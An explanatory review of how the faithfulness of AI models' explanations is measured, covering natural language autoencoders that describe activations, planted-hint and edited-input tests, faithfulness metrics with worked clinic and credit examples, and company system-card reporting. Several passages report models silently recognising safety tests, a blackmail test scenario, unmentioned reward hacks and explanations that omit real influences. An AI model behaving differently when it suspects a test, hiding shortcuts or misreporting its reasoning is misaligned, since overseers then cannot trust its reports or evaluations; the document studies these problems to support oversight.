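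FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the clinic took one activation from a record with exertional pain and one from a record without it. Their average is (0.5, 0.5).

| Record | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
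|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exertional pain | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| No exertional pain | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The loss is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15, and the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises passages of text, with instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where each passage ends. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor continues to train on those descriptions. The NLAs in the study, which read three Claude models, reached an FVE of 0.6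 to 0.8.

The first stage affects the wording of the descriptions. They may refer to what a model expects or suspects partly because Claude wrote the examples that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

### What a good reconstruction can hide

The loss doesn't require the description to mean what it appears to mean. The two models could develop a private code in which, for example, paragraph order carries information. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose.

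Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by changing the descriptions and measuring the FVE again. A code based on exact wording or order should stop working when the text is paraphrased, its points are shuffled or it is translated into French. These three changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but both changes also remove real content. The checks make an elaborate code unlikely in these NLAs, though more training could still produce one.

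A verbalizer can also score highly by copying the input. Working with Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions. On average, its descriptions repeated a run of 11.2 tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while the version that copied reached about 0.8. The models and activations differ from those in the Anthropic study, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an FVE in the 0.6s doesn't require any insight into what the model is doing.

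The standard descriptions seem to contain more than copied text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text. This is the test Li and colleagues wanted, and the NLA passed it. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen with the text alone, so the descriptions mainly made explicit what a more capable model could have inferred from the text.

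### True themes and false details

FVE measures how closely an activation can be reconstructed from its description, not what share of the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check them against the text the target had read. Many of the specific claims were false. For example, one description of a passage about Korean history included the false claim that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal chronicles. Claims about the general theme were more often right, and so were claims that recurred at several positions in the text. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

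This can happen because a false detail may still help the reconstructor. Suppose an NLA describes the clinic's record as "a man with chest pain after climbing stairs". The record doesn't mention stairs, but the phrase conveys exertional chest pain, so deleting it would make the reconstruction worse. Deleting a true claim might not affect the reconstruction if another sentence implies the same thing.

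Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy in individual cases, so they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a stricter test, which reverses a claim instead of deleting it and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. It also finds cases where the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

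When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer of them but became vaguer. For a page of music listings, the standard NLA produced "indie music blog in Washington DC", while the penalised one produced "music listing involving release or artist context". The second description is harder to prove wrong but less informative. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase improved accuracy with much less loss of detail.

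### Counting what the descriptions mention

Checking a description against the text can test only its claims about the text. Users of NLAs are usually more interested in claims about the model itself, which have no known correct answers to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied one such claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. This matters because safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it suspected a test.

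They sampled 50 positions from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A judge model decided whether each description showed awareness of a test, and they flagged the response if any of the 50 did. The FVE can be computed automatically, but they needed a judge to count a theme in free text. The judge's instructions were hard to write because the judge had to accept "thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which names a benchmark, but reject "Indian chemistry exam format", which only describes the format of the task. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. They don't report kappa, but it would have been about 0.83 if one description in ten had shown awareness.

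The judge flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of the 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote. The judge flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests.

To check whether these flags reflected something in the model, the researchers changed its activations and, separately, the test questions. Pushing the activations towards those produced by a prompt that announces a test raised the number of flags, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Making the test questions more realistic lowered the number or left it unchanged, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model believes it is being tested, or that such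 a belief changed its answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the percentages only to compare tests or conditions, because the percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. Suppose a random 1% of the descriptions from every response mention a test. Sampling 10 positions would flag 10% of the responses, sampling 50 would flag 39%, and sampling 200 would flag 87%. Sampling can also miss the relevant passage. On a test that gave Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test, apparently because the mention took up a small part of a long response.

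### From a description to a reason

A description may mention exertional pain even if the pain didn't lead the clinic's model to answer "heart disease". Researchers can test whether it did by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme about a carrot, which it normally ended with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each description, original and edited, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half of the time.

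In another experiment, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave odd numbers more often, as the user had asked, although neither word refers to a number. Both results suggest that the descriptions captured something the model was using. But the second result is fragile because the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The clinic could run a similar test by changing "pain on exertion" to "pain at rest" in the description and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

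Bazzani and Mossing tested more directly whether a description reveals why a model gave an answer. They showed 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B with a black square marking the right option, followed by one with the square on a wrong option. The square misled the model in some cases, but in others the model would have given the same wrong answer without it. The researchers distinguished these cases by removing the square and asking again. A judge model then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the square had influenced the answer.

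The judge's estimates stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, although the reconstructions kept getting better. None of the researchers' changes to the NLA helped much. Scores on two other tests, including one on the methods a model used to solve mathematics problems, fell as training continued. A developer who chose the NLA with the highest FVE could therefore get one that is worse at explaining answers.

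Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), who found that NLAs and several other activation-reading methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limit for the doctor, who asks "why?" largely to learn what would have changed the diagnosis.

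NLAs have been more useful for suggesting reasons nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model began its reply. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

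In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing NLAs to lightly retrained versions of the NLAs' target models. The reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model. Descriptions of the difference between the old and new activations revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs monitors on deployed models that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but that its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and now concentrates on problems such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. This has become more urgent because Claude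 Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

The compute required limits how much of a conversation anyone can examine this way. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 400-token medical record would produce about 200,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A clinic that uses a closed commercial model can't apply the method because it has no access to the activations.

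## Why the measures disagree, and how to choose one for a purpose

The clinic could score one explanation in several of these ways and get conflicting results, because the six approaches check explanations against different things. A poor explanation can do well on any one of them. Doctors may give full marks to an explanation that leaves out a planted hint, and an explanation that mentions the hint may not help anyone predict the model's next diagnosis.

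| Approach | Question | What the answer is checked against | Who or what checks | What a high score means | How a poor explanation can score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality ratings | "Why?" | A rubric or the reader's opinion | People or a judge model | Readers find it convincing or useful | It gives good reasons that the model did not use |
| Planted hints | "Why?", with a hint in the prompt | A hint that changed the answer | A keyword search or judge model | The model admits this influence | It mentions every hint, decisive or not |
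| Edited inputs | "Why?", before or after an edit | The shift in the prediction | A program, often with a judge model | It names facts that moved the prediction | It names the right facts but misdescribes their role |
| Restricted answers | "Which word?" or "What weights?" | The effect of removing the word, or weights estimated from choices | A program | The word or weights fit the model's behaviour | The form has no room for the real reason |
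| Predicting other answers | "Why?", then a related case | The model's answer to the related case | People or predictor models | It helps observers predict the model | It omits an influence that is the same in every case |
| Reading activations | A question to a verbalizer, or none | A known answer, or the original activation | A judge model or reconstructor | The text contains information from the activation | It copies the input, or adds false details that help reconstruction |

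Ratings are the only approach that uses neither the model's behaviour nor its internal state, so their conflicts with the other approaches are unsurprising. Conflicts among the other approaches are more puzzling, because researchers have presented most of them as measures of faithfulness.

### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts come from choices that the idea of faithfulness leaves open. A faithful explanation gives an accurate account of how the model behaves on an input. To turn that into a number, someone has to decide:

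- which comparisons count, such as the record without the chest pain or the record with nothing but the chest pain
- which result favours the explanation, such as a large drop in the probability of "heart disease" or a small one
- how to combine the results, for example by averaging them or calculating a correlation

They write the score of an explanation *e* for an input *x* as

score(e, x) = A[ℓ(ω)], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

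Here ν determines which comparisons to make and how often, ℓ marks each comparison, and A combines the marks. Eight published measures can be rewritten in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Three reward an explanation if disturbing the features it names changes the prediction. Another three reward it if those features are enough to support the prediction, or if disturbing the other features has no effect. The remaining two compare an explanation's numerical weights with the changes in the model's score that those weights should predict.

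Two measures are *rank-non-equivalent* if, for at least one prediction, the first scores explanation A above explanation B and the second scores B above A. A measure that gives A 60% and B 40% ranks them the same way as one that gives them 90% and 80%, so different scores alone don't meet this definition. Since one reversal is enough, two rank-non-equivalent measures may still rank explanations the same way in most cases.

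Suppose the clinic's model gives a second patient a 75% probability of heart disease because of three findings: chest pain during exercise, a flat ST segment and high cholesterol. One explanation names the chest pain and another the ST segment. The clinic deletes findings from the record and runs the model again.

| Findings left in the record | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.75 |
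| ST segment and cholesterol | 0.70 |
| Chest pain and cholesterol | 0.55 |
| Chest pain only | 0.50 |
| ST segment only | 0.20 |

*Comprehensiveness* is the drop in probability after deleting the finding that the explanation names. *Sufficiency* is the drop after deleting everything else.

| Finding named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 |
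| ST segment | 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20 | 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 |

The ST segment scores highest on comprehensiveness and chest pain scores highest on sufficiency, and both results are correct. Chest pain alone gets the model to 50%, but the ST segment and cholesterol together can almost replace it. The ST segment has little effect alone but a large one when cholesterol is also high. A doctor can use comprehensiveness to find which single finding the diagnosis depended on most, and sufficiency to find which would go furthest towards the same diagnosis by itself.

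Shanklin and colleagues use an invented model with four features to prove that these two measures and a third are pairwise rank-non-equivalent. The third measure, *infidelity*, applies to explanations that give each feature a weight. In their example, it is the average squared difference between a feature's weight and the drop in the model's score after removing that feature. The score starts at 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The other two measures treat the two features with the most weight as the ones the explanation names.

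| Weights in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first gives every feature exactly the right weight, but it scores worst on the other two measures. By themselves, the two features it ranks highest support a score of only 1 out of 20.

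These results are about highlighted features and feature weights, but it seems reasonable to infer that they apply to prose too. Like highlighting, a sentence such as "Chest pain and a flat ST segment suggest heart disease" leaves open whether the prediction needed those findings and whether they were enough for it. But prose adds a step that isn't in the formal framework, because someone has to decide which findings the sentence cites before any comparison. Many tests of prose also pool thousands of explanations, while the framework is for scoring one explanation of one input.

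Prose does have an advantage here, because the doctor can ask the model to be more specific. If she asks "Would you have given the same answer without the chest pain?", the reply is a definite claim, and the obvious way to check it is to delete the chest pain. But she has then chosen the finding herself and lost some of the benefit of an open question.

Some disagreements come from measurement errors, which can occur even when people agree exactly on what to measure. Young compared three classifiers that scored the same replies differently, probably because of both errors and differences in definition. Careful human labels could help expose the errors, but more data won't settle the differences in definition.

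### Do the tests measure faithfulness at all?

When Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the field in 2020, they found many tests of faithfulness but no consistent formal definition. They traced the tests to three assumptions, without vouching for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
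- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

The clinic's second patient violates the third assumption, because the effect of the ST segment depends on the cholesterol. Complex models will almost always violate such assumptions somewhere, so a determined researcher can find a counterexample to any explanation method and declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive, which is one reason they prefer a graded definition of faithfulness. Under a graded definition, the clinic might rely on its model's explanations for typical cases of chest pain but not for patients under thirty.

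They also object to tests that depend on knowing the correct answer, because an explanation method should work for wrong predictions too. Madsen and colleagues' pass rates have this problem, since they count only cases the model had classified correctly.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in their 2026 opinion paper that the three assumptions fail for language models, so tests built on them are poorly suited to self-explanations. Language models can answer identical prompts differently, which undermines the first assumption. They can also change an answer over a trivial edit, which undermines the second. They may also answer from general knowledge instead of the edited text, which undermines the third. For example, models can keep predicting the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it.

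Careful design, such as the repeated runs that Matton and colleagues used, can reduce the first two problems. The third is partly evidence about the explanations. As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, if a model says that certain words led to its prediction but makes the same prediction without them, the explanation may well be unfaithful.

Their main proposal is to assess whether explanations help people make better decisions, as well as whether the explanations are faithful. The clinic could have doctors diagnose some patients with only the model's answer and others with its explanation as well, then compare the doctors' accuracy, their speed and how often they wrongly overrode the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would count the result as evidence that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful.

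Herrewijnen and colleagues regard usefulness as a complement to faithfulness because, in their view, people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This fits poorly with their suggestion that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate instead of accounts of the model's reasoning. A doctor can safely use a sound argument about an ST segment even if the model reached its answer some other way. She needs the explanation to be faithful when she uses it to decide how far to trust the model. The paper contains no experiments, so it can't show how often useful explanations are also faithful.

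Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that the tests measure only self-consistency. The answer and the explanation could agree even if they came from different parts of the model, so Parcalabescu and Frank want evidence from inside it. Shanklin and colleagues, by contrast, take the model's behaviour as the standard. Behaviour is enough for a doctor who wants to know which facts would have changed a diagnosis. If she worries about how the model will act in untested situations, she has more reason to want evidence about its internal workings.

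Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, to see how much the results differed. For the smallest Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The models are now old, but the spread is still instructive.

GPT-2's results on the same task show how the scoring rule can produce such a spread. Five of the tests edited the prompt or the chain of thought, and GPT-2 was insensitive to the edits. Two of these tests count an unchanged answer as a pass, and GPT-2 scored 100% on both. The other three cut the chain of thought short, replace it with dots or insert a mistake. They count an unchanged answer as a failure, on the theory that a model that relied on its written reasoning would answer differently after the edit, and GPT-2 scored 0% on all three.

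Parcalabescu and Frank also propose a measure of their own, *CC-SHAP*. It estimates how much each piece of the input contributes to the answer, and separately how much it contributes to the explanation, by hiding random sets of words and recording how the model's output probabilities change. The score compares the two sets of contributions:

CC-SHAP = Σ aᵢeᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ eᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the share that piece i contributes to the answer, and eᵢ is the share it contributes to the explanation. Suppose the shares for chest pain, ST segment and cholesterol are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for the explanation. The score is then (0.12 + 0.06 + 0.06) / √(0.46 × 0.44) ≈ 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. The cholesterol reading influenced the explanation far more than it influenced the diagnosis.

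CC-SHAP avoids the need to interpret the prose by ignoring what it means. If a model wrote that chest pain was unimportant, its explanation might depend on the words "chest pain" as heavily as if it had written that chest pain was important. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP is another measure of self-consistency, though it gets closer to how the model uses its input.

### How a purpose narrows the choice

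Shanklin and colleagues examine a case where the law settles part of the question. When a US lender refuses someone credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to send an *adverse action notice* giving the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose how to select the reasons.

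Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions in these notices. The notices are also meant to show applicants where they fell short and let them correct any errors in their records.

These requirements exclude quality ratings as the main measure, because applicants could find a notice clear and convincing when it is false. They also favour a test that replaces the applicant's details with those of someone who only just qualified, because the notice explains why the lender refused this person instead of approving them. One method in the official interpretation similarly compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A comparison with an ideal applicant could mislead. If the ideal applicant had a 25-year credit history, a 10-year history might look like a fault even though 8 years would have been enough.

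The law is less helpful when factors interact. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method measures risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default. It starts from an approved reference applicant and switches the factors to the real applicant's values one at a time. It does this in every possible order and averages how much switching each factor raises the log-odds. The factors with the highest averages go on the notice.

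In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (using most of one's available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only together. Missed payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. When the factors are switched one at a time, whichever of the two interacting factors is switched later gets all 4 points. Each is later in half of the possible orders, so each averages 2.

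| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Drop in log-odds after correcting only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting the credit history or the utilization would help the applicant more. If the utilization figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports using a reference applicant near the approval line but doesn't settle how to divide the effects of interacting factors.

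The bank's method is for models with a fixed list of inputs. If a lender used a language model to decide applications and explain the decisions, similar reasoning would favour editing whole facts and checking whether the explanation names those that affected the decision. The lender would also need to search for influences that nobody had listed, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, since one purpose of the notice is to discourage discrimination. A high normalized simulatability gain would not be enough, because an explanation that omits one principal reason can still help people predict most of the model's other decisions.

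The clinic might need a different measure. If doctors mainly want to anticipate the model's answers, the clinic should test whether explanations help them do that on cases that vary as its patients do. If someone suspects that the model favours records from one hospital, editing the hospital's name is a more direct test. If nobody has a specific suspicion, free-text explanations and verbalizer descriptions can suggest some, which the clinic should then check by editing the records, even if the reconstruction score is good.

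### What AI companies report

AI companies describe their tests of new models in system cards. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* included studies of whether the model's extended reasoning was faithful. By September 2025, as Mayne and colleagues noted, the company had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithfulness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains that the company's best earlier tests relied on kinds of subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models. This was too pessimistic about planted hints, because Sonnet 4.5 still follows them, though less often when they point to a wrong answer.

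Anthropic nevertheless expected Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. It had reviewed a large sample of reasoning from late in training and a smaller set of transcripts from automated tests, and found no case where the reasoning was clearly misleading about what the model did next. Such a review can catch a model that writes down one plan and follows another, but it is much less likely to catch an influence that never appears in the text. Sonnet 4.5's income explanation that left out race and marital status would have looked normal to a reviewer who had not seen the second record.

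Two figures from 2026 reports measure something narrower than how accurately a model answers when a user asks "why?" According to the newsletter writer akulakov, Anthropic used verbalizers in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in an April system card. In about 29% of test sessions, the model's activations indicated that it recognised the test although it did not say so. The other figure is the share of unmentioned reward hacks in Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The two aren't comparable, because a model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it has omitted something it did, whereas a model that silently recognises a test may not have acted on that recognition.

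Companies can also disclose how they trained the model to write its reasoning. In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had again not trained on the model's chain of thought. This helps readers interpret a score, because training can change what a model mentions, as the penalty in Google's run did.

### What a published score should disclose

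A claim that a model's explanations are "60% faithful" is almost impossible to interpret. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind a score and the reasons for them. For language models, Young also wants researchers to publish the full prompts for any judge models.

For its planted-hint test, the clinic could report that it added a cardiologist's opinion to 1,000 records and that the model switched to the hinted answer in 200 of them. It would give the exact model version, the wording of the "why" question, and whether the explanation came before or after the answer. If one judge model detected an acknowledgement of the hint in 60% of the 200 explanations and another in 48%, the clinic would publish both figures, along with each judge's kappa with a doctor's labels. It would also report how many of the other 800 explanations credited the cardiologist.

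The clinic should repeat the test and publish the variation between runs. Parcalabescu and Frank ran their tests three times on one task, and the results of the existing tests varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time. The clinic should also ask the developer whether it trained the model on this kind of test, since such training can raise the score without improving explanations in general. Finally, the report should list the influences the clinic tested, because an acknowledgement rate for a cardiologist's opinion is not evidence that the model's explanations would mention the influence of the patient's sex or of the hospital that sent the record.
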